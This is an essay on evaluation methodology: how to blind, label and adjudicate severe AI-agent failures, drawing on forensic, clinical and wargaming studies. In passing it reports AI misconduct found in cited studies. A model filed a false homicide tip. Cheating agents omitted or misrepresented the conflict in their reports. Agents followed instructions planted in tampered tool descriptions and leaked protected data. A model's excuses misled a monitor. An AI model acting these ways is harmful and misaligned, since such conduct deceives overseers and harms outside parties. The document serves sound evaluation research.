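Preregistered AI safety evaluations appear to be rare. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in the field, which is a judgment rather than a count. His own study, which scored 60,112 responses from six models, is one of the larger exceptions, as is Ozer and Nti's. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which simulated groups of AI agents under social pressure, registered three of its four studies on OSF. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) kept its decision rules and their consequences in its own repository and treated any undisclosed departure from the rules as voiding the test.

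These studies measured behaviour in experiments that the researchers designed, and none reviewed severe incidents at an AI company. Companies and government institutes may have date-stamped internal protocols, but outsiders cannot check them without seeing them.

Reynolds gives the most detailed plan for the labelling itself, but he has not yet carried it out with human reviewers. In the first stage, reviewers with different expertise would label the same answers separately, without having to reach a consensus. One might judge whether an answer complied with a policy, and another whether the model had understood a quotation.

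In the second stage, an adjudicator would work out why the reviewers disagreed before assigning any final label. The plan allows four causes: a mistake in applying the code, different information, a badly worded test item, or a real conflict between the criteria. Items that nobody can settle would stay labelled as ambiguous. This should stop a majority vote from hiding a faulty definition. But the planned study would cover only the 54 short answers from Reynolds's pilot, which use harmless words such as colours, so it would provide little evidence about reviewing long agent transcripts.

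In Reynolds's pilot, one item told models to follow "the previous instruction" after giving two conflicting ones. He had decided beforehand that a correct answer would point out the ambiguity, but all three models chose a colour, and not all chose the same one. He came to doubt his expected answer but left it unchanged because he had seen the responses. He plans to leave that decision to people who haven't seen them.

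In another case he did change the rules. He had frozen the pass marks for a later study, then realised that they would favour exaggerated estimates. He withdrew them openly before collecting any data, so no result could have influenced him.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Labels and rules fixed in advance may not cover the worst failures. Probably no one would have listed "submits a false tip about a homicide" before Anthropic's model did so. Companies also differ in how well they plan for unexpected risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 0% for identifying unknown risks, because it described no process for finding new kinds of risk before deployment.

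Vaccaro replies that preregistration lets researchers report any finding, provided they label unplanned ones as exploratory. Ozer and Nti's most striking result was unplanned. After reading the transcripts, they designed new labels for concealment and applied them to 467 cheating episodes. In 159 of these, the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict, but its report omitted it or misrepresented the code.

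This reply is only partly adequate for severe failures. A company that discovers an unexpected kind of intrusion should stop the test and warn the victim immediately, without waiting for a registered follow-up. The protocol governs only whether the event may enter a planned comparison between versions. There are three ways to allow for unexpected events in such a comparison.

The simplest is an open category, like the "other" label in CAISI's rubric for cheating. Reviewers will fill it with whatever seems odd unless it has a general test, such as harm to a real person or organisation outside the evaluation. Its effect on the decision must also be fixed. Suppose two of the nine severe runs from the new version fit no listed type. If they count, the gap between versions is six and the developer delays the release; otherwise the gap is four and the release goes ahead. An eleventh line in the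 specimen protocol could state that open-category events count towards the decision but appear separately in the report.

Another option is to have someone write the new definition without knowing which version produced the transcripts, so that they cannot deliberately favour one version. The definition would still come from the same transcripts in which it will be used to count failures. If only the new version submitted web forms, a definition based on those transcripts will count against the new version whoever writes it, while the old version may have had odd habits that nobody turned into a category.

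Evaluators can deal with that problem by randomly splitting the runs in two, writing their definitions from one half and counting events only in the other. This works well for common behaviour. If a type of failure occurs in k runs, the chance that both halves contain at least one of them is about 1 − 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That is about 94% for five runs, 50% for two and zero for one. The method is therefore least useful for the rare events that matter most.

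AI evaluators have an advantage over clinical researchers because they can often rerun the test. After the first unexpected failure, they can write a definition, register it and apply it to new runs in a safer environment. A company could also register the definition before searching the rest of its old transcripts. But if a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, evaluators need about 3,000 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When a failure has happened only once, they may learn more by investigating it than by running more tests.

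## What reviewers can be kept from knowing

Even a careful rule leaves some events open to interpretation, and reviewers can then decide based on what they know about the system. Ahmed and Abbas (2026) describe an extreme case from their own work in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*. They tested whether AI agents would misuse their tools after an attacker tampered with the tools' descriptions, for example by adding an instruction to forward confidential records. Their grading software received a flag showing whether a run had used tampered descriptions. When the flag was on, the software could class an ordinary task that needed two tools as a successful attack, even though it classed the same behaviour as harmless when the flag was off.

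When Ahmed and Abbas regraded the cases without the flag, 58 of the 70 the software had labelled as attacks or attempted attacks turned out to be harmless work the user had authorised. The regrading left three verified leaks of protected data and one other unauthorised message across the whole test. People rarely apply such a crude rule, but they can make the same mistake without noticing.

### What to withhold

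| Fact | How it can sway a label | When a reviewer may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and developer | Reputation, loyalty or rivalry | Rarely, when deciding what happened |
| Old or new version | An expectation that the new version is safer | Only after labelling, to compare versions |
| Safeguards on or off | An expectation of failures when they are off | To judge whether the model tried to get around them |
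| Automated verdict | A pull towards the machine's answer | To check the machine's reasoning, after a first label |
| Other reviewers' votes | Deference to a colleague | To resolve a disagreement |
| The study's hypothesis | A tendency to read doubtful cases as the study predicts | Not needed for labelling |
| Eventual harm | A tendency to treat a bad outcome as proof of bad conduct | When the severity scale measures actual harm |

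Much of the evidence for these biases comes from forensic science. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after the experimenters led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

Knowing someone else's verdict can have a similar effect. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, examiners who had once declared a match tended to abandon it when they heard of an erroneous match in an earlier evaluation. The paper cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines, and names ambiguity as one factor in whether bias changes a decision. Agent transcripts are often ambiguous, so their reviewers are probably susceptible too.

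### Knowing how it turned out

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to judge cases that were identical except for the outcome. The anaesthetists were less likely to call the care appropriate when the patient suffered permanent harm than when the harm was temporary.

In a more recent experiment, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 participants, mostly emergency doctors, rated the care in four cases. In three cases, participants gave lower ratings after a bad outcome than after a good one or none. The exception was a headache case in which the researchers had designed the care to be excellent. An outcome would plausibly matter most when the conduct is debatable, but one case cannot show that ratings of clear-cut conduct are free of this bias.

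The false homicide tip went to spam. If it had instead taken up a week of detectives' time, the model would have done the same thing, but many reviewers would probably judge it more harshly. A reviewer grading the model's conduct, or its potential for harm, should therefore not learn the outcome. If the protocol also needs a measure of actual harm, someone else can record that separately.

### Building a packet

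Each reviewer receives an *evidence packet*, a standard set of material about one event. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for computer-using agents, each packet for the human check contained the run record, the user's instruction, tool descriptions, the computer environment's responses and the safety rule for that case. Two of the project's own annotators labelled 216 runs separately and agreed on 210. This suggests such packets can support consistent labels, although annotators who agree can both be wrong.

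Someone who will not label the events should prepare the packets. This person replaces the names of the model, developer and version with codes, and keeps the key that links the codes to the runs. Each packet needs its own code, because if every run from the new version were marked "B", a reviewer who identified one would have identified them all.

Reviewers can be kept from seeing a model's name and other details that might identify it. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine AI models carried out 178 scientific requests from real users, and three language models judged the results. The researchers replaced folder names with coded identifiers, removed model and company names from the text, and withheld the cost of each run because prices can reveal the supplier. They also locked the output files and compared digests from before and after the judging, which confirmed that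 no judge had altered them.

A second person should then compare each packet with the original record to check that no needed evidence is missing. A company's redactions protect its secrets, but these removals serve only to keep the label fair, so there is little reason to keep a doubtful removal. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, faced the problem of missing evidence when they asked a doctor whether ten AI-written clinical notes had really left out something important. Eight of the ten packets showed only part of the note, and the doctor declined to judge two of those. A reviewer who needs more material should be able to request it, and the packet builder should then send it to every reviewer of that event.

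In a later exercise, Fox and colleagues used software to confirm that nothing on the reviewer's screen varied with the hidden machine grade. An AI evaluator could run a similar check for version names, dates and file sizes.

The packet builder releases the packets in random order, because reviewers can easily tell versions apart when the runs arrive in batches by version. Giving each reviewer a different order also prevents tiredness from affecting the same events every time.

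The selection of runs can also reveal the automated verdict. If reviewers receive only the 40 runs that the detector flagged, they know that it found something suspicious in each one. The specimen protocol already requires them to read 200 unflagged runs, so mixing these with the flagged ones would hide the detector's verdict without adding any reading.

### How blinding leaks

A model's style can remain visible after all these precautions. Two of the three judges in K-Bench were also among the nine models tested, so they scored their own work without being told it was theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs 7.90 out of 10 on average, about 0.2 points below the average from the other two judges. It scored the other eight models' runs about a full point below those judges. It was much less strict with itself than with the other models, and Brueckner and colleagues put the difference at 0.83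 points. For Grok 4.5, the other judge that scored itself, the difference was only 0.11.

The gap of 0.83 was about twice the distance between the top two models in the overall ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the only judge to rank itself first. It may have recognised its own style, or it may give high scores to the qualities its own answers happen to have. The experiment could not separate the two explanations. People may also recognise a model's style, especially engineers who read its output every day.

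Names often reappear in places that a simple search misses. A tool's output may contain a company's web address, or an error message may include the model's name. Dates in the logs can also reveal which version of the model was tested, as can the test software if the old and new versions ran on different releases of it. Testing both versions on the same software during the same week removes several of these clues.

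A clue can also pass through an intermediate step. Ahmed and Abbas wrote software to detect graders that use the test condition. It caught direct uses of the condition but missed a test case in which an earlier step had turned the condition into what looked like a record of behaviour.

Blinding is harder when a case has been in the news. Anyone who followed the story of the false police tip would recognise that transcript within a few lines and know the developer and the outcome. Reviewers should say when they recognise a case, so that someone else can label it. If an incident is so famous that every suitable reviewer may recognise it, it is more honest to call the review unblinded.

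Rewriting a model's messages in neutral prose would hide its style but could change the evidence. Leaving the messages out is safer when the question concerns only actions, and might also keep reviewers from being misled by the model's excuses, as Anthropic's offline monitor was. But reviewers have to read the messages to judge whether the model deceived someone.

### Testing whether reviewers could tell

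The simplest way to test the blinding is to ask reviewers to guess which version produced each run and explain how they could tell. They have to guess after recording the run's label, because asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues.

Suppose that 16 of the 40 flagged runs in the invented example came from the old version and 24 from the new. A reviewer who always answers "new" will be right 60% of the time without having noticed anything, so the overall share of correct guesses is misleading. A better score takes the share of correct guesses for each version, adds the two and subtracts one:

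score = (share of old runs guessed correctly) + (share of new runs guessed correctly) − 1

The score averages 0 for a reviewer whose guesses are unrelated to the version and is 1 for a reviewer who is always right. A reviewer who correctly identifies 10 of the 16 old runs (62.5%) and 18 of the 24 new ones (75%) scores 0.375. A reviewer who labeled the same number of runs "new" at random would score at least that high only about 2% of the time.

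Reviewers can score well at guessing the version even if the packets did not leak it. If the new version fails more severely, a reviewer who suspects this will guess "new" for the worst runs and often be right. The reviewers' explanations can help distinguish this from a leak, as can scoring their guesses on the harmless runs alone.

When there are few runs, a low score is only weak evidence that a reviewer can't tell the versions apart. Even with 20 runs from each version, a reviewer who identifies the version correctly 60% of the time would go undetected about two times in three at the usual 5% significance level.

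Guesses also cannot show whether the knowledge changed any labels. Ahmed and Abbas recommend testing grading software for this directly, by changing the test condition while keeping the recorded behaviour the same, and rejecting the grader if any label changes. An evaluator could try something similar with people by marking practice packets "old" or "new" at random and comparing the labels. The reviewers would need to agree to possible deception beforehand and learn the truth afterwards.

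### Measurement and endorsement

Confirming a machine's verdict after seeing it is different from reaching the same verdict alone, and Fox and colleagues separate the two. In some of their checks, the question made sense only if the doctor saw the machine's answer. One check, for example, showed a quote and a fact that software had extracted from a consultation, and asked whether the quote supported the fact. They call the result of such a check an *endorsement*, meaning that a clinician looked and did not object. They reserve the word *measurement* for checks in which the machine's verdict was hidden.

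In three endorsement checks, where the doctor saw the machine's verdict, the doctor agreed with it on all 24 items. In a blinded check of the seriousness of various facts, the doctor gave the same grade as the machine on 14 of 20. These checks asked different questions, so the difference in agreement does not measure the effect of seeing the verdict. Blinded agreement can also be complete. On ten notes where two automated methods disagreed, the doctor sided with the same method every time without knowing which method had given which answer.

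A second exercise comes closer to a direct comparison. It included ten facts that the software had graded as critical and reported missing from a note. Working blind, the doctor graded only one of the ten as critical. Later that day, after seeing the software's grades and reasoning, the doctor reconsidered and graded six as critical. The doctor had access to the full transcript of the consultation both times.

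There are two plausible explanations. The doctor had graded all 24 facts in under eight minutes, or about 20 seconds each, so the machine's reasoning may have drawn the doctor's attention to something important. In one case, a cough mattered more because the patient also had signs in the calf that suggested a blood clot. But seeing the word "critical" may also have made the doctor more likely to choose it.

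The procedure also made agreement more likely. The doctor reconsidered only the 15 facts the two had disagreed on, so agreement could rise but not fall. A fairer second pass would have included the nine they had agreed on. Fox and colleagues report both sets of figures, with the blind set first.

The doctor also had a disclosed conflict of interest as an author of the study who had designed the instruments under test and knew the study's claims before starting. Hiding the machine's verdict does not remove that conflict. A clinician with no role in the study later applied the same severity scale, blind, to 12 findings from a companion audit, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on three. This is good evidence that the scale can be applied consistently, but nobody outside the group has checked the judgements in the main study.

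An AI developer that reports "two experts confirmed the detector's findings" could be describing either kind of check, so its report should state what the experts saw before they answered and whether they had a stake in the result.

### When the hidden fact is evidence

The main difficulty with blinding is that it may remove context reviewers need to judge authorisation and intent. They can't tell whether a model attacked a computer or tested it with permission without knowing what the evaluators allowed, or whether it lied without knowing what information it had.

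Authorisation is easier to judge blind. Ahmed and Abbas's corrected grading rule compares each action with a plan of permitted actions that existed before the run, and no longer uses the test condition. Two reviewers also labelled 96 of the cases without knowing the model, the condition or any earlier label, and agreed on all of them, although only the authors vouch for the blinding. Reviewers of severe failures could likewise see the model's instructions and the list of permitted targets, with neutral descriptions in place of company names.

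It is harder for reviewers to judge an agent's intent without learning which condition it was in. In each of the three verified leaks, an agent read an internal note, which it was allowed to do, and then sent the contents to an outbox without permission. A reviewer can tell from the plan alone that sending them was unauthorised. To find out whether the agent was following a planted instruction, the reviewer would have to read what the agent was told about its tools, which would reveal the tampering.

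Forensic scientists use *linear sequential unmasking*, in which examiners receive information in stages. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that an examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can then make only limited changes to the first analysis and must document them.

The method addresses mistakes like the FBI's in 2004, when it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official review found circular reasoning, in which features of Mayfield's print influenced what examiners saw in the print from Spain. Dror (2025) notes in *Biased and Biasing* that the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly in response. Mayfield's print was relevant evidence, so examiners had to see it eventually.

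An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of information. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it, examiners should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

AI reviewers could follow the same principle by labelling each event twice. In the first pass, they would see the instructions, the permitted targets, the tool calls and the results. They would decide whether the action met the written definition and how severe it was, then lock that label. In the second pass, they would see the model's reasoning and the state of the safeguards, followed by the developer's explanation. They could change the label only if they named the new fact that justified the change.

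The first pass needs a "cannot tell yet" option for questions such as deception, because reviewers would otherwise have to guess and might then defend their guess. The second pass should cover every event, including those everyone already agrees on, to avoid the imbalance in the clinical-notes study.

Labeling in two passes takes longer and doesn't remove bias from the second label, but it lets readers see how much the added context changed the labels. The protocol must specify beforehand which label to use for which decision. The first label is usually better for comparing versions, since reviewers gave it before seeing the most revealing context, while the second is better for deciding how to respond to a single incident.

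In the invented example, the first pass might find three severe runs from the old version and nine from the new, a gap large enough to delay the release. Suppose reviewers downgrade four of the nine and none of the three in the second pass. The gap falls to two, and on those labels the release would go ahead. The four changes are probably right if they rest on written permission that the first packets left out, but the first labels deserve more trust if the changes rest on the developer's view that the model meant no harm.

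## From separate votes to a final label

Reviewers who see the same packet and apply the same rule will still disagree about some events. Someone then has to turn the separate votes into one label, and the method they use can change the count.

Each reviewer first works alone. They record a label and a short reason that cites the relevant messages in the transcript, then lock both. Someone who hasn't voted compares the labels. If the reviewers agree, their label becomes final. If not, a third reviewer decides, or the two meet to discuss the run. The final label goes into the record beside the original ones, with a note of who settled it and why.

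The written reasons help show why reviewers disagree. If one reviewer cites a failed login and the other cites a successful one forty messages later, the first probably missed the later login, and rereading should settle the matter. If both cite the same message, they may be reading the rule differently, and the rule may need clearer wording. Keeping the original labels lets outsiders see how many results depended on how disagreements were resolved.

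The third reviewer should not see the first two votes. But a reviewer who receives only disputed runs will know that each one is doubtful. Mixing in some runs that the first two reviewers agreed on hides this, and may also reveal mistakes they both made.

### Voting rules

In the invented example, both reviewers called 8 of the 40 flagged runs severe and disagreed on another 8. The third reviewer called 4 of those disputed runs severe. Requiring unanimity gives 8 severe events, a majority gives 12, and counting any single vote gives 16. Under the majority rule, the third reviewer doesn't need to read the other 32 runs, because the first two reviewers already agree on them.

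The voting rule could decide whether the developer releases the model. Suppose the 8 unanimous events include 2 from the old version and 6 from the new, while the 16 events counted under either of the other rules include 5 from the old and 11 from the new. The new version then has 4 more events than the old under unanimity and 6 more under the other rules. With the specimen protocol's threshold of 5, the release would go ahead only under unanimity, so the voting rule also has to be fixed beforehand.

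Stricter voting rules produce fewer false alarms but miss more severe events. The table assumes that each reviewer recognises 80% of severe events, wrongly calls 10% of harmless runs severe, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Severe events caught | Harmless runs called severe |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two reviewers | 64% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 3% |
| Either of two reviewers | 96% | 19% |

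A majority vote usually helps less than it would if reviewers made mistakes independently, because the same misleading passage can fool all of them. A single vote is enough for a step that is easy to reverse, such as pausing a test while someone checks. A majority is a reasonable default for comparing versions.

### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of runs to which two reviewers gave the same label. On the flagged runs, this is 32 out of 40, or 80%. If a developer counted all 2,000 runs and treated the 1,960 unflagged ones as runs that both reviewers called harmless, raw agreement would be 99.6%, although most of the runs went unread. It would still be 98.8% if each reviewer had called 12 runs severe and they had not chosen any of the same runs.

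*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance figure is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept their own share of "severe" labels but assigned them at random. If each reviewer cast the "severe" vote in four of the eight disputed runs, each called 12 of the 40 runs severe. By chance, both would then say "severe" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "not severe" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

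*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "severe" labels across the two reviewers.

*Positive agreement* covers only the runs that at least one reviewer called severe, which matter most here. It is twice the number of runs that both reviewers called severe, divided by the total number of "severe" labels they gave. In this example it is 16/24, or 67%, so when one reviewer calls a run severe, the other agrees two times in three.

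| Measure | 40 flagged runs | All 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 99.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
| Positive agreement | 67% | 67% |

Only positive agreement is unaffected by adding harmless runs. When severe events are rare, AC1 can be close to 1 even if reviewers disagree about many of them. Statisticians often report AC1 because kappa can be low when nearly all labels are the same, even if reviewers agree on most cases. But kappa does better here, approaching the positive agreement of 0.67 as the number of harmless runs grows.

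For rare events, a review should therefore report positive agreement and the counts behind it: how many runs both reviewers called severe, how many neither did, and how many each called severe alone. If it also reports kappa or AC1, it should calculate them only from runs that both reviewers read. Positive agreement can still be imprecise. In the example, only 16 runs had a severe rating from at least one reviewer, so the 95% interval around 67% extends from about 40% to 86%.

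### Two blinded annotators on tau2-bench

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used most of this procedure with real reviewers in a study of customer-service agents. Im tested two AI models on the airline and retail tasks in tau2-bench, a public benchmark with a simulated customer and a database. The benchmark's policies forbid some requests, such as certain cancellations, so the agent sometimes has to refuse. Im ran both models on 90 tasks under four sets of safety checks, repeating each combination three times, for 2,160 runs ("episodes" in the paper).

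Two people separately labelled 120 of these runs, answering three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They saw the policy, the full transcript and any changes to the data, but not which model was involved, which safety checks were on, the benchmark's expected answer or any automated verdict.

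The two annotators were blinded but not independent. One was Im, who knew what the study was meant to test, and the other was a colleague at the same company who had not helped design it.

The two reviewers disagreed most about policy, giving the same answer on only 65% of runs. Following a procedure set in advance, they met once to clarify the question. They agreed to judge whether the final result complied with the policy, ignoring any mistakes the agent had corrected. Each then separately relabelled all 120 runs on that question.

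| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | 84% | 0.686 | 0.685 | 83% |
| Policy followed, before the meeting | 65% | 0.317 | 0.315 | at least 59% |
| Policy followed, after the meeting | 74% | 0.306 | 0.595 | 46% |
| Right decision about the data | 75% | 0.477 | 0.526 | 67% |

The last column is calculated from Im's published figures. Here a "positive" case is a "no" answer, meaning the agent did something wrong.

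The meeting seems to have helped when measured by raw agreement and AC1, but kappa barely changed and positive agreement fell. Under the new criterion, both annotators found more runs compliant, so they agreed more often that a run was compliant, but they agreed less often about which runs broke the policy. One annotator marked 20 violations and the other 37, with only 13 in common. These runs may have been harder to judge than most, since Im chose them partly to cover different patterns of disagreement among automated evaluators.

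The two annotators disagreed on at least one of the three questions in 62 of the 120 runs. They settled these disagreements at a second meeting, wrote down a justification for each decision and kept the original labels. They were allowed to leave a case unresolved but never did.

The final count of policy violations was 37. It would have been 13 if both annotators' votes had been required, and 44 if one vote had been enough. The total therefore depended heavily on a discussion between the two annotators, who were colleagues and one of whom was the author. Im repeated the analysis using only labels on which the annotators had agreed before the discussion. The main conclusions held for the other two questions, but the ranking of automated evaluators on policy changed, and Im makes no claim about which evaluator judges policy best.

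### When discussion helps

When two reviewers discuss their labels, one may correct a mistake after the other points out something they missed, or may give way because the other is more senior or sounds more certain. Agreement rises in both cases, so higher agreement after a meeting does not show that the labels are better.

It helps to compare ratings made after a discussion with those of people who took no part in it. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital cases with dangerous laboratory results, such as very low potassium, and judged whether medical care had caused the problem. They then discussed their ratings in pairs and rated the cases again. The researchers measured reliability on a scale where 1 means differences in the ratings reflect only differences between the cases.

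Reliability between partners rose from 0.46 to 0.71 after discussion, but between physicians from different pairs it rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. The partners had mostly learned to agree with each other. If the discussions had mainly uncovered overlooked facts, agreement between separate pairs reading the same records should have risen more.

An AI evaluator could check for this by giving some disputed runs to two separate pairs of reviewers. Here too, anyone who changes a label should have to name what persuaded them. A reviewer who cannot should keep the original label and let a third person decide.

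Some questions remain difficult however reviewers combine their votes. In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of whether better care would have prevented 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, doctors who read the records judged that 22.7% of the patients might have survived with optimal care, and that 6% of the deaths were probably or definitely preventable.

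In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues (2016) reanalysed these reviews alongside a British set covering 191 deaths. They estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.23 for the American deaths and 0.27 for the British ones, so less than a third of the variation in ratings reflected how preventable the deaths were. The rest came from differences between doctors and other inconsistencies. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that fewer than 1% of the deaths were probably or definitely preventable.

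The adjustment made such a difference because a high rating from one doctor is often one that most colleagues would not give. Counting every such rating inflates the total, and a rule that accepts any single vote does the same.

Adding reviewers makes the average rating more reliable, but slowly. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.23, averaging three reviews gives a reliability of 0.47, and reaching 0.8 takes 14 reviews.

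*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports good reliability when doctors judged whether an adverse event had occurred, but only fair reliability when they judged whether it was preventable. Reviewers of AI transcripts will probably also agree more easily on whether a model entered a real company's server than on whether a clearer prompt would have stopped it.

### Model judges as reviewers

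Besides screening transcripts, a language model could cast one vote in a review or replace all the human reviewers. METR relied on AI analysts in its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Im's results show why letting a model decide alone would be risky.

The main judge in the study was GPT-4.1 mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. It read a transcript and returned a pass or a fail. When it judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs, and it usually erred towards a pass, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

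The human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on whether it was given the policy and the full transcript. Having this judge vote three times would hardly help, because it would usually repeat the same mistake.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When it also received the policy text, it caught all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct on every question. It would be a poor final judge, though it might work as a detector if people had time to check for false alarms. All of these judges came from one company, so the results don't show how a panel of models from several companies would perform.

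A simple program did better on the forbidden changes. It compared whether a task called for a change with whether one had occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 correct runs. It caught them all partly because of how Im defined them, since a change counted as forbidden only if the task called for none. The program also missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the annotators found the decision about the data wrong. In most of these, the agent made a needed change but got its content or timing wrong.

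An AI evaluator could divide the work similarly. A program can check each contacted server against the list of permitted targets, while reviewers judge questions such as whether a message was deceptive.

A model judge also needs the whole record. In another part of Im's study, a model read a shortened version of the conversation and checked the agent's proposed changes before the agent could make them. In one run it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mainly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status began at character 950 of a message that the software had cut off after 800 characters. Im found a similar fault in the software that prepared packets for the human annotators, and fixed it before they started.

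### What wargames add

Military wargames have long needed umpires because nobody can look up what an imaginary move would have achieved. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applied the umpires' methods to AI judges. In *rigid* adjudication, a rulebook determines the result. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, the judge can adjust the rulebook's answer within limits and must explain why. In *free* adjudication, the judge decides without a rulebook. A panel can also combine several judges' views.

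The test used 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about the Hugging Face incident. Each action succeeded or failed on the roll of a die, and the adjudicator set how high the roll had to be. Epstein kept the actions and rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator.

The judge's freedom appeared to affect consistency more than the choice of model did. When the same model judged the actions a second time, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14% to 16% under free adjudication. Switching between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than repeating the same judge did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

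A judge that starts from a fixed number will vary less, and the exercise had no correct answers to measure accuracy against. A model can be highly consistent and still miss nearly every forbidden change, as Im's judge did. Epstein's paper has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein runs the wargaming consultancy that produced the exercise.

A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Two review panels could likewise each report 12 severe runs while disagreeing about which runs were severe. Publishing a label for each run, with the run identified by a code if necessary, would reveal such disagreements.

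Disagreement among the panel's members was not a useful sign of which rulings were fragile, since the spread of their estimates had almost no correlation with whether the panel overturned the rulebook's outcome. Members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. An evaluator who gives model judges a "cannot tell" option should first check that they use it when evidence is missing.

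Epstein also recommends stating how many rulings support each conclusion. One finding from the exercise depended on 190 rulings and held in every adjudicator's first run. Another depended on 15 and changed under four of the six AI adjudicators. The release decision in the invented example is similarly fragile, since changing two labels would reverse it.

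## What blinded adjudication has changed in clinical trials

Clinical trials offer the best measurements of what blinded review changes because many of them label the same events twice. A doctor at the patient's hospital reports a suspected stroke or heart attack. A *clinical event committee*, a central panel of specialists who do not know which treatment the patient received, then decides whether the event meets the trial's definition. Researchers can calculate the trial's result from each set of labels to see whether the committee changed it.

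### How a committee works

The POINT trial tested whether adding clopidogrel to aspirin prevented strokes in 4,881 patients who had just had a minor stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the trial's adjudication committee handled 467 events.

For each event, the hospital sent a packet with a checklist, redacted medical notes, scan reports, laboratory results and a short account by the local doctor. Software randomly chose two specialists in the relevant field, who classified the event separately. If they disagreed, a third specialist classified it. If the third agreed with neither, the committee's chair decided.

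The system had gaps that an AI evaluator could avoid. Adjudicators could not use it to ask the hospital for missing details, and nobody sent them the same event twice to check their consistency. They also knew the local doctor's diagnosis, which they had to confirm or reject. In Fox and colleagues' terms, this is closer to endorsement than measurement, and it may partly explain why committees and doctors so often agree.

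### Results with and without the committee

ADVANCE was a larger trial, with 11,140 patients who had type 2 diabetes. It tested blood-pressure drugs and intensive control of blood glucose at the same time. In the blood-pressure comparison, neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the real drugs. In the glucose comparison, both knew which treatment the patient was getting, and only the committee was blinded.

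*Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) reports that doctors recorded at least one main outcome, such as a stroke, heart attack or serious kidney damage, in 2,443 patients. The trial's adjudication committee confirmed these outcomes in 2,077 of them (85%). It added 48 more patients after searching the trial's records for events that doctors had missed or misclassified, which brought the total to 2,125.

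These changes barely affected the estimated benefit of either treatment, and POINT gave similar results. The table shows *hazard ratios*, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio below 1 means fewer events in the treated group.

| Trial and outcome | Doctors' labels (95% interval) | Committee's labels (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE, blood-pressure drugs | 0.92 (0.85 to 1.01) | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
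| ADVANCE, glucose control | 0.92 (0.85 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.98) |
| POINT, strokes, heart attacks and related deaths | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| POINT, major bleeding | 2.58 (1.19 to 5.58) | 2.32 (1.10 to 4.87) |

Doctors and committees still disagreed about individual cases. In POINT, doctors found major bleeding in 32 patients and the committee in 33, but they agreed on only 77.5% of the events. In ADVANCE, the committee accepted all 1,031 reported deaths but attributed 95 of them to heart or circulatory disease where doctors had recorded a different cause or no cause.

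Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed 12 studies of adjudication in other stroke trials and likewise found no trial whose result would have changed without it. In the nine trials with cost estimates, adjudication cost an average of about £2,300 for each decision it changed.

The reviewers had written half of the 12 studies themselves, and another 74 trials that might have qualified for their main analysis did not supply enough data. The comparison may also understate what committees contribute, because local doctors may take more care when they know someone will check their work.

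### Random and one-sided errors

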